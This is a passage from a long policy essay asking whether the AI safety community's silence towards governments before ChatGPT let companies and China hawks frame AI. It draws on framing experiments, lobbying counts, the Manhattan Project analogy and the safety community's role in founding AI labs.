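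Segerie also did a keyword search of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, and found "superintelligence" in fifteen and "takeover" in one. A reader had an AI model check the same submissions by meaning and found that 108 (7 per cent) raised loss of control or something like it. Segerie accepted that his search had been too narrow, but after reading the relevant submissions he still thought that fewer than 1 per cent discussed extinction or anything comparable.

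Segerie blames part of this on self-censorship, including his own. Nearly all the think tanks whose staff discuss extinction freely with him are vague about it in public. CeSIA once removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional. Around ten organisations invited it to join their submission to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call for limits on AI, but the text named no dangers because they feared that an official who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined and sent its own.

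This happened years after ChatGPT, when no one could reasonably hope to hide AGI from governments. Much of the guardedness was therefore about looking respectable, and it continued after any fear of starting a race had passed.

The number of advocates matters at least as much as their candour. American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, according to figures Segerie takes from a former advocacy group in Washington. He thinks perhaps five people in France regularly meet policymakers and journalists about the risks of AI. If the field has so few advocates in 2026, it could have done very little advocacy in 2017, even if everyone in it had been determined to speak.

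Dean Ball, whose objections to early regulation came up in the last section, offers a different explanation. After the AI summit in Delhi in 2026, he said that many policymakers had heard of AGI and dismissed it. He said that mentioning it was slightly discrediting in global policy circles, because people took it for an American imperialist idea. Segerie answers that such officials need to hear about it from somebody who isn't American. That may be right, but the officials Ball describes had already heard some version of the argument and didn't believe it, so silence doesn't explain their view.

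### The case for speaking plainly

Officials were more receptive in 2023 than MIRI had expected, which helped turn it towards policy and public communication. Lisa Thiergart, a member of its staff, disagreed with that choice. She argued that government science advisers needed stronger technical evidence of the danger, and that MIRI was better suited to producing it than to making philosophical arguments to the public. If she was right, officials lacked strong technical evidence as well as people willing to warn them.

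In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), MIRI's president, Nate Soares, urged people, especially those in policy jobs, to name the problem they actually worry about. He described a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. One of them went no further than saying that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was far more worried about superintelligence wiping everybody out, perhaps starting within three years.

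Soares's other evidence was the response to his forthcoming book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five gave strong praise, one gave qualified praise and one had no time. Soares also acknowledged that few celebrities answered his cold emails, most people who work in AI declined to comment, and members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public.

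The veto of California's SB 1047 doesn't settle whether the bill should have been blunter, because it fits both sides' explanations equally well. Soares had advised the bill's drafters to say openly that AI threatened extinction and to write rules that matched. A friend who helped draft it thought the veto proved him wrong, since even the mild version had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought the bill failed because it was mild. Politicians saw annual safety reports and concluded that this was ordinary red tape for a promising industry, since drafters who really believed that everyone might die would have asked for more than paperwork. According to Soares, his friend later admitted that the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their idea of what Washington would accept, but wasn't sure that a blunter bill would have done better in 2023.

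A commenter made the more serious objection that opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had improved, which would mean that blunt speakers were taking credit for a change they had done little to cause. Soares replied that congressional staff had received him well in the summer of 2023, and that the dinner took place in late 2024, before some of the most striking advances. He also thought that earlier blunt conversations had helped to move opinion. But all of this happened after ChatGPT had let anyone try AI for themselves, so it can't separate the effect of speaking bluntly from the effect of ChatGPT.

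Another commenter worried about what officials would do once they were alarmed. He pointed out that Iranian leftists had confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime, and that much then depended on how it ended. Someone who believes a badly designed halt could make things worse has an honest reason to give officials more detailed advice than "stop."

### Could it have worked in 2017?

Much of what made the later briefings succeed did not exist in 2017. García Martínez found that if she just told a politician that AI might cause extinction, he would ask how, and she lacked the authority to convince him. So she began by showing him the 2023 statement and its list of famous signatories. In 2017 an advocate could have shown a politician the Asilomar principles, guidelines for AI that Stephen Hawking and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had signed. But planning in proportion to the scale of any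 catastrophic risk was just one of the 23 principles, and most of the profession was still sceptical.

He also couldn't have tried the technology, because no program in 2017 could write even a mediocre speech. In 2025 such programs existed, but many British politicians still found it hard to imagine one leading to a catastrophe. García Martínez herself partly credits her later success to visible harms such as sexualised deepfakes, and to the pace of AI development.

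Later experience does undermine the confidence with which people predicted failure. Wasil expected ridicule but got questions instead. ControlAI heard that no politician would sign, but it found more than a hundred who would. MIRI, which had thought about these dangers for longer than almost anyone, misjudged how the public would react. These predictions were all too pessimistic, and hardly anyone in the community had met enough legislators to know better. Someone who said in 2017 that officials would never listen was probably guessing too. The guess may have been right that year, but it had very little evidence to support it.

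As few as three people could have tested this by spending 2017 visiting legislators. They would probably have collected few signatures and passed no law, but they might have met a handful of staffers who remembered them in November 2022, and learned early that offices want a one-page draft bill. However, ControlAI went from no contacts to 125 supporters in 16 months, which suggests that a late start can be made up fairly quickly once the subject is getting a lot of attention.

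It began nearly two years after ChatGPT's release. Andrea says almost nobody was then telling lawmakers directly about the risk of extinction from superintelligence. The attention hazard can't justify silence during those two years, because governments already knew about the technology and companies were already racing to build it.

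## Did it let AI companies and China hawks define the issue first?

Officials who think of AI as a weapon ask how to keep China from getting it. Those who think of it as a product ask manufacturers which rules they could accept, and those who think it might escape human control ask whether anyone should build it. Critics of the AI safety community's reticence say that officials had come to see AI as a weapon and a product before anyone told them about loss of control. Even if that is true, it matters only if the first way officials understand an issue has a lasting advantage over later ones.

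### Does the first frame last?

Framing changes how much weight people give to considerations they already care about. In a classic experiment, people who read an editorial about free speech were more willing to let a hate group hold a rally than people who read one about public safety. When people hear strong arguments from both sides at once, the effects of the frames tend to cancel out.

People usually hear competing political arguments at different times. Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied the effect of such gaps in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), with one experiment on the Patriot Act, an American surveillance law, and another on limits to urban sprawl. The Patriot Act experiment had 1,302 participants, according to The Journalist's Resource. In the sprawl experiment, some participants first read that limits would preserve open space, and later that they would make housing more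 expensive. These participants came to oppose the limits, because the first message had faded and most people went by the latest one. The pattern was weaker for the Patriot Act, and people who had formed strong opinions at the start tended to keep them.

Druckman got the opposite result two years later with a different experimental design. In *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) pointed out that participants in such experiments hear almost nothing about the subject between sessions, whereas in a real debate the side that started early keeps repeating itself and people look things up. They recruited 547 students and local residents for a study of opinions on whether the government should provide health care for everyone. Participants who could choose their own reading after seeing the first frame kept the opinion it had given them and rejected the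 opposing frame when it came. Hearing the first frame several times had the same effect.

AI policy looks more like the health care experiment, which supports the critics' argument. A congressional staffer who worked on defence around 2020 heard about China constantly and chose what to read. But neither experiment lasted for years or included an event like the release of ChatGPT, which gave people a reason to reconsider partway through. The participants also weren't officials, whose opinions depend partly on who controls their budgets.

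One experiment did involve politicians. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Compared with a control email, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and a story by 34 per cent. Legislators responded to an ethical framing as readily as to an economic one. LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that this was true of both parties, and that different policy frames were "still in play." Responding to an email doesn't commit a legislator to a vote, but state legislatures went on to pass the first American laws on frontier AI, so it matters that their members had not made up their minds.

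### How AI became a contest with China

The contest with China was not the first framing of AI to catch on in Congress. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) searched 1,477 tweets about AI that members of Congress sent from 2017 to 2019 for words associated with three frames. It found innovation in 417 tweets, ethics in 413 and international competition in 187, with some tweets counted under more than one frame. Over the three years, competition rose from almost nothing to about a quarter of the members' AI tweets, while ethics, which included bias, human rights and safety, rose from almost nothing to about half.

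Schiff had no separate category for AGI or loss of control, though he noted that a safety frame became popular later. It may have been absent from the main frames of those years because the people who cared about it were keeping quiet, or because politicians had heard of it and found it too far-fetched to tweet about.

He also checked whether members of Congress followed the public. In weeks when public tweeting about AI rose by a typical amount, members tweeted about it roughly 22 per cent more. He found no such link for tweets about competition. Schiff suggests that on this subject members may have been listening to experts in geopolitics and the military instead. Several of those experts came from the safety community.

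Congress created the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. NSCAI's *The Final Report* gives its mandate as recommending ways to advance AI to meet the country's security and defence needs. The commissioners finished in March 2021. Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report* describes the two pillars of their strategy as defending America in the AI era and winning the technology competition, with the aim of making the country "AI-ready by 2025." The commissioners took it for granted that there was a race for AI supremacy, though they wrote in NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* that it was not like the space race to the moon.

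The commissioners gave AGI very little space in a report of some 750 pages, although at least two of the fifteen knew the subject. Jason Matheny had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had organised a panel of AI scientists on the field's long-term future in 2009. Nobody outside the commission knows whether either of them pressed the subject. It would have been awkward to argue that AI might be too dangerous to advance on a commission that Congress had told to advance it. Four of the commissioners, including Horvitz, worked for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and would have had to explain that conclusion to their employers.

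People from the safety community had a clearer part in chip policy. In 2020 Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn argued in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that the United States and its allies should restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, so that China would have to keep buying its best chips from democracies. Both had worked at Matheny's think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Flynn had also been at the Future of Humanity Institute. Khan later worked on technology at the National Security Council.

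On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, or much of the equipment for making them, without a licence. This went further than the proposal by Khan and Flynn, who had wanted China to keep buying chips. Officials justified the controls mainly by citing China's weapons programmes and military modernisation, and did not mention the danger of losing control of AI. Some people in the safety community liked the policy because chips are the part of AI development that a government can most easily count and withhold, but officials could support it without hearing that reason.

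ChatGPT came out less than two months later. So the hawks did define the issue first, in the sense that the most important American AI policy before ChatGPT treated AI as a contest with China. But the critics' story leaves out that people from the safety community helped make that policy, using their access to the right officials to talk about chips.

Leopold Aschenbrenner did talk about AGI, and his message was even more hawkish. He had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, and before that at a fund for effective altruist projects. In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024, he argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible, that superintelligence would give its owner an overwhelming military advantage, and that the United States had to build it before China did. He expected the American government to end up running the project. He also gave a chapter to the difficulty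 of controlling systems smarter than their makers, but a Pentagon official could skip that chapter and still find a plan for beating China to superintelligence.

That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its leading recommendation. It is unclear how much Aschenbrenner influenced the commissioners. They understood that AGI might be enormously powerful, which the safety community had once hoped governments would not notice, but they paid much less attention to the possibility that nobody could control it.

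The Trump administration made winning the AI race official policy in July 2025 with its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan called for removing regulations, building data centres faster and selling American AI abroad. It also backed research into how models work internally, and called for the government's testing centre to evaluate frontier models for national security threats. A few of the safety community's ideas could therefore find a place in a hawkish plan, provided that they seemed to help America win.

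AI would probably have become part of the struggle with China whatever the community said before 2023, because Washington already treated telecoms equipment, ordinary chips and social media apps that way. But the community could have changed the advice its own people gave. Matheny and his colleagues were among the few in national security who knew the arguments about both competition with China and loss of control. With more encouragement from their friends, they might have told officials about loss of control as well as chips. This might also have produced a call for an American AGI project in 2021 instead of 2024. Such attention would hardly have reduced the hawks' influence on the issue, and the next section discusses whether it would have sped up AI.

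### What the companies asked for

AI companies gave a gentler account, in which AI was a promising technology with some serious risks, its makers understood those risks best, and any rules should be flexible enough to let them keep developing it.

The best evidence that silence helped AI companies and China hawks comes from a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, appeared with Christina Montgomery of IBM and the scientist Gary Marcus. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out a warning Altman had written years earlier, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs. Altman answered by talking about jobs. Marcus later pointed out that Altman had not told the senators what he feared most, and Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would cause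 significant harm to the world.

Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee and had the sentence about extinction in front of him, but he still thought it was about jobs, and the man best placed to correct him ran an AI company. An hour-long briefing for his staff in 2022 would have prevented the misunderstanding.

Altman proposed an agency that would license the most powerful models, and many people in the safety community wanted something similar. But later that month he was in Europe, where lawmakers were writing the EU's AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) quotes him as saying that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act and would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't. He soon withdrew the threat.

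In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect their models from theft. The commitments were voluntary because officials had no law that let them require these measures. They drew partly on the work of the safety community, whose members had been developing such tests. Some of the people making the commitments had come from that community, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety. The companies' account of AI was therefore never wholly separate from the community's, which is one reason outside critics often treat the two as the same.

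Brussels has the clearest record of who was talking to officials. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Companies and trade associations had 84 of them (Google alone had ten), civil society groups had twelve, and academics or research institutes had one. Members of the European Parliament reported 277 meetings on AI that year. About two-thirds (185) were with industry, up from 56 per cent between 2019 and 2022, while civil society's share fell from 13 per cent to about 10.

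The companies used this access to seek specific changes to the Act. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should focus on the risks of applications, not on the technology, which would have left the duties with whoever used a model instead of whoever built it. OpenAI had made the same argument shortly before it released ChatGPT. Meta sent national governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of provisions. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that a company had not put on the market. In 2026, lawyers were disputing the status of these unreleased models under the Act.

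By these counts, a single safety organisation that met a senior Commission official once a month would have roughly doubled civil society's total. The effect on the law is harder to guess, because the counts don't distinguish courtesy calls from negotiations, and the companies lost a good part of the argument despite having most of the meetings. In November 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory claimed that Big Tech had "largely succeeded" in blocking requirements for foundation models, but the following month negotiators agreed on an Act with a set of duties for those models.

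The digital industry's lobbying budget in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* estimates that the industry has 890 full-time lobbyists, up from 699 in 2023. A few non-profits could not plausibly have matched that by starting their advocacy early. An early start would have helped them, if at all, by giving officials an idea of the problem before industry lobbyists explained it.

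The United States still relied mainly on promises from AI companies three years after the first set. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but they were still supervising themselves, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. The word "superintelligence" would have embarrassed most officials in 2016, and now it was in the title of a presidential agreement.

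### When the safety community got there first

The critics' chronology fits the years before ChatGPT, but it fits poorly with the months just after its release, when politicians who had ignored AI were forming their first opinions of it.

On 22 March 2023, eight weeks before Altman's hearing, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not pause. Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who made modern AI possible, were among those who signed it. A week later, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that a pause was not enough and that the world should shut AI development down. The one-sentence statement on extinction that Akash Wasil took to his meetings in Congress followed in May. No company paused, but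 anyone in government who read a newspaper that spring would have come across the idea that AI might kill everyone.

Russell and Bengio testified before Blumenthal's subcommittee on 25 July, alongside Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Russell wrote in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* that he studied how people could keep power, forever, over things more powerful than themselves. He said that building AGI without knowing how to control it carried risks as severe as human extinction. He noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading about the speech the next morning. Russell advised preparing now, even if there turned out to have been plenty of time.

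The senator who mistook a warning about extinction for one about unemployment heard the full argument from two of the field's best-known scientists at another hearing only ten weeks later. If the long silence had let the companies define the issue for senators, the senators did not hold that view very firmly.

Russell's testimony also shows how hard it is to describe the danger of AI without advertising how valuable it could be. He estimated that general-purpose AI could be worth about $14 quadrillion, and compared that prize to a gigantic magnet that pulls harder as we get closer. A China hawk on the subcommittee could have remembered only the dollar figure.

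The high point came in November 2023, when Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The signatories included China and the United States, which had cut off China's supply of advanced chips a year earlier. For a short time, the governments that hawks saw as rivals in a race agreed on the safety community's description of the problem.

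The declaration's influence didn't last. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing statement. That is roughly what Chong and Druckman's experiments would predict, with the latest message displacing the one before. It also weakens the case that an early start would have helped. If a declaration by 28 governments could lose its force in fifteen months, a briefing in 2017 seems unlikely to have still been shaping policy in 2025.

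The health care experiment leaves room for the critics' argument. Repetition made the first frame stick, and someone has to do the repeating. ControlAI, whose staff now brief legislators full-time, started its campaign in Parliament only in late 2024, a year after Bletchley. The companies and the hawks had no such gap. On this reading, starting early would have helped mostly because the community would still have had an organisation in place when attention shifted elsewhere.

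The message itself may also have been a problem. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths and have trouble imagining exponential growth. They tested messages on 1,063 people and favour talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Some of the researchers run campaigns for a living, so they have a professional interest in the result. If they are right, five more years of talk about superintelligence might have done little to move voters.

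### The critics who would have preferred more silence

Some people who work on AI policy object to the safety community speaking up at all. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, took this view in a position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). The group says it takes long-term risks seriously, but it objects that AGI gets far too much attention when existing systems already discriminate against people, exploit the workers who train them and use a great deal of energy.

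They argue that people who treat AGI as inevitable stop asking what kinds of AI society wants and who should build them, and ask only how to control superintelligence. They also object that multiplying even a 1 per cent chance of extinction, a figure that is only somebody's judgement, by all the people who might ever live makes any harm to people alive today look negligible. And they think the worry suits AI companies, whose profits are safe if superintelligence stays under control and won't matter if it doesn't. A company can look responsible by funding research on extinction risk, while rules on discrimination or energy use would soon cost it money.

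Loi and colleagues don't discuss the community's early silence. But if they are right that talk of AGI draws attention from present harms, the silence did some good, because a campaign in 2017 would have drawn attention from those harms. Their example of what such a campaign might have achieved is Open Philanthropy's fellowship, which placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. The following year, Heinrich was one of the four senators who led the Senate's forums on AI. This is evidence that the fellowship gained access, but not that Heinrich neglected anything because of it.

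In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about its present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Present harms remained the greater concern throughout.

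*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, cautions that Hoes and Gilardi's result is about individuals, who can worry about two things at once more easily than a committee can hold two hearings. The result counts against the idea that individuals are distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

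The early years offer a rough test of that. By the end of 2019, about half of Congress's tweets on AI touched on ethics, and the safety community was hardly competing for attention. Yet the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have made companies check their automated systems for bias, was introduced that year and never passed. In Washington, the silence did little for the people AlgorithmWatch wants to protect. Europe supports the group's argument better. The Commission's 2021 proposal concentrated on AI in immigration, education and similar areas, and it might not have done so if officials had spent the previous three years hearing about superintelligence. But when negotiators turned to the most powerful models in 2023, they added rules for them and kept the rules on high-risk uses.

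The charge that AGI talk serves industry is harder to dismiss. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues against one version of it, that warnings of extinction attract investment by creating hype. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have both attracted investors and alarmed people about the risks. But the paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could well distract governments from present harms.

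That describes the 2026 accord fairly well. It also suggests that the effect of a warning depends on who gives it. Russell told the Senate that AI might end in human extinction. In the same testimony, he covered bias, disinformation and jobs, and said systems that defame real people should not stay on the market. The six companies that signed the accord also acknowledged superintelligence, but the remedy they accepted was an auditor.

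## Did the silence delay a race between states?

The people who kept quiet feared a particular sequence of events:

1. Officials hear about AGI.
2. They come to believe that it will decide which country is most powerful.
3. They fund it.
4. A rival government notices and funds it too.
5. AGI arrives sooner, from builders who take less care.

Silence delayed a race between states only if a warning from the safety community would have started one. The White House and the Pentagon had both heard of AGI by early 2017 and thought it too distant to matter. A warning would have had to change their minds, persuade them to spend money, and then alarm Beijing or Moscow.

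### The physicists who told a president

Something like this happened in 1939, after an attempt at silence failed. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After German chemists split the uranium atom at the end of 1938, he asked other physicists to withhold their results. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused. Two days after one of the team's papers appeared in April 1939, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about a new kind of explosive.

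That August, Szilard gave up on silence. He helped Albert Einstein write a letter telling President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany seemed interested. The United States went on to build the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project, which cost about 0.4 per cent of the country's GDP in its most expensive year.

But Germany wasn't racing to build a bomb, as its leaders had decided against a crash programme in June 1942, partly because their physicists thought a bomb would come too late to affect the war. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, and was the only scientist to resign over it. Einstein came to regard signing the letter as the great mistake of his life. Without the scientists' warning, the United States might have built the bomb years later, since few peacetime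 governments would have paid so much for an unproven weapon.

American experts made a similar mistake after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. The CIA and the Air Force predicted that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach the United States. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, worked 70-hour weeks on the problem and didn't join the generous pension scheme because he doubted he would live to collect. In his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, he recalls a secret estimate from 1961 that put the Soviet total at four. The United States already had about forty at the time and continued to build more.

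These stories apply only partly to AGI. Einstein's letter alone did not start a crash programme. Roosevelt's uranium committee began with $6,000, and he approved a serious effort only in October 1941, after British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible and might be ready in time for the war. Nobody could have written such a report about AGI in 2017, because nobody knew how to build it. The Pentagon's nearest equivalent was the JASON study, which recommended keeping work on AGI modest.

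Einstein also asked Roosevelt to speed up uranium research, whereas the safety groups would have asked for safety research or restraint. Officials could still have ignored that request and kept the idea of AGI. The missile gap scare arose from false beliefs about the Soviet arsenal, but a campaigner could have warned officials that AGI was dangerous without claiming that China was ahead.

Silence can even reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. The AI safety community did not have this problem, because it discussed its worries on public web forums.

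The safety community also discussed races between states fairly openly. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a 2018 meeting that many of the safety groups attended, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues thought an AGI race might be harder to manage than the nuclear one. They reasoned that companies could expect to profit from AGI, while hardly anyone wants to fire a nuclear weapon, that small developers could afford to work on AI, and that inspectors would struggle to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones. The white paper underestimated the cost of AI development. By 2026 the leading models needed enormous data centres, which satellites can photograph and only a few companies can afford. But it was right about profit, which gives companies a reason to build AGI even if no government has heard of it.

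### Would a persuaded government have built it?

A critic of the safety community has made one of the best cases for staying silent towards governments. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that if campaigners convince the US government that AI is the key to the future and too dangerous for private companies, it will "drive research and development for military purposes" rather than regulate AI to a halt. He says the government has done this with every powerful new technology for a century.

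Ben Buchanan's list of technologies that were developed with defence money, from nuclear weapons to microprocessors, supports him. Biological weapons are a more complicated example, because they show that a government can give up a technology it considers too dangerous. But the United States had developed them for more than 25 years before President Nixon renounced them in 1969, and the Soviet Union, which assumed that the Americans would cheat, secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

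Half of Landau-Taylor's prediction has come true. The Trump administration is eager to win the AI race, and in 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. But by late 2026 the government was still buying AI from private companies and had not taken over their research. It had little need to, because the companies were already building the technology at their own expense. A president who became convinced in 2017 would have found a much smaller industry and might have decided to build it up.

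The US government had the hardware to train GPT-3 two years before OpenAI released it, but had no reason to think that the experiment was worth trying. The Department of Energy's Summit supercomputer, which opened in Tennessee in 2018, contained more than 27,000 graphics chips of the type that OpenAI later used to train GPT-3. Lambda, a company that rents out computing power, estimated that training GPT-3 on one such chip would take 355 years. Divided evenly among Summit's chips, the work would take about five days, though a real training run would have taken longer.

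This is the best reason to think that early persuasion could have sped things up. Persuasion alone would not have been enough, though, because in 2018 even most AI researchers did not expect simply making language models bigger to work so well. An official who believed in AGI could easily have funded robots or simulated brains instead.

### A board game gets there first

Governments became excited about AI without help from safety campaigners. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in Seoul. Within days the South Korean government promised about $860 million for AI research over five years. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in Wuzhen, China, and two months later China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment." That September,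 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

The timing doesn't prove that Ke Jie's loss caused the Chinese plan. Officials had presumably started drafting it before the match, and they could also study the White House's AI reports from the previous year. But either explanation makes the safety community's silence less important, because a government deciding whether to take AI seriously could watch the match and read the American plans.

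Most of these governments wanted AI for industry, public services or weapons, and were not trying to build AGI. Duettmann and colleagues list nine countries that had adopted national AI strategies by 2018, and note that most such initiatives did not name AGI as a goal. They also cite a 2017 survey in which the researcher Seth Baum found 45 projects trying to build AGI. Most were in companies or universities, and just over half were in the United States. The few with military connections were American academic projects with grants from military funders such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

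In 2017, states were already competing over AI but hardly at all over AGI. The silence came too late to prevent competition over AI, but it could still have delayed competition over AGI.

### Who paid for frontier AI?

Companies started the AGI race and have paid for most of it. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest more than $600 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and chips, though some of that computing power runs ordinary websites and office software. Public budgets are far smaller. The Pentagon requested about $13 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, much of it for drones, and the European Union hopes to put €20 billion into very large AI computing centres over several years, with private investors sharing the cost.

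China is probably an exception. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that the country would invest up to $98 billion in AI that year, $56 billion of it from the government. Still, the Chinese models that compete with American ones come from firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

In 2017, a government programme of $1 billion a year would have been the largest AGI project in the world. DeepMind spent about $440 million that year, and OpenAI spent less than $10 million on cloud computing. Spending in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to whether keeping governments uninformed made a difference in the years of silence. Private funding was enough to reach frontier AI without a state project, but a state project might still have got there sooner.

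simeon_c (2022), in *AGI Timelines in Governance*, a forum analysis posted less than three weeks after ChatGPT's release, expected states to matter mainly if AGI came late. If it came before 2030, he thought there was an 85 per cent chance that an organisation already working on it would build it, because a newcomer could not quickly match the leading companies' accumulated expertise. If it came after 2030, he gave an 80 per cent chance that some governments would be in the race.

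He nevertheless leaned towards keeping AGI out of the public eye if it was coming soon. He wrote that campaigners can hardly explain why AI is dangerous without explaining why it is powerful, so they might persuade governments to enter the race earlier. He was only 60 per cent confident that this advice suited an early AGI better than a late one, and warned that his estimates could easily change. He also limited the advice to governments that didn't yet know much about AGI.

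His two arguments are in tension. If governments in 2022 had too little time to catch up before 2030, alerting them would not have brought an early AGI much closer. But a government that began in 2016 would have had fourteen years, and could have hired researchers before the companies built such a lead. His reasoning therefore supports silence in 2016 better than silence in 2022, when he was writing.

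### The people who built AI had heard the warning

The safety community was much less cautious with technologists and donors than with officials. Landau-Taylor describes how this helped start three of the leading AI companies. Peter Thiel, an investor and MIRI donor, met one of DeepMind's founders at a MIRI event and became the company's first investor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, also invested early.

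OpenAI's origins were even closer to the community. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI safety, where Elon Musk and the AI scientist Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on the subject. By the end of the year they had co-founded OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky got a seat on OpenAI's board.

In 2021 Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, and her brother Dario left OpenAI, citing worries about safety, and founded Anthropic. It soon received $500 million from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who was effective altruism's second-largest donor until his arrest for fraud. The community also supplied the companies with researchers. From 2015 onwards, effective altruist conferences invited the heads of AI laboratories to speak and recruit, and hardly anyone objected publicly until 2022.

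Landau-Taylor is hostile to the movement, and he isn't the only critic to make this charge. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) accuses people who warn of extinction of doing their best to speed AI up. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said something similar on Twitter in 2023. He wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding, had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI, and had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Altman was probably teasing a critic, but he was in a position to know why OpenAI began.

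Events went almost exactly as the people who stayed silent had feared, but between companies rather than states. Musk and Altman heard that superintelligence might be possible and took the idea seriously. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if nobody could stop AI, someone other than Google should build it first. They funded OpenAI as a rival to Google, which already owned DeepMind. When OpenAI released ChatGPT seven years later, Google rushed out its own chatbot and merged its two main AI laboratories.

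In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked two of the community's leaders, including the head of MIRI at the time, whether raising awareness might inspire people to speed up the research. According to him, both knew the argument and thought this entirely plausible, but neither explained why the benefits of raising awareness would outweigh this risk. He concedes that his own version of the fear was "too grandiose." He had imagined a contest with foreign projects, but American companies ended up competing with each other for profit.

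It is uncertain how much these introductions sped up AI. DeepMind's founders were talented and determined, and would probably have found other investors. Google had started its own deep learning team in 2011. But AlphaGo, which did much to interest governments in AI, came from a company that safety donors had helped to fund. Talking to billionaires may have cancelled out any delay the community achieved by staying away from governments.

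### What governments did once they were alert

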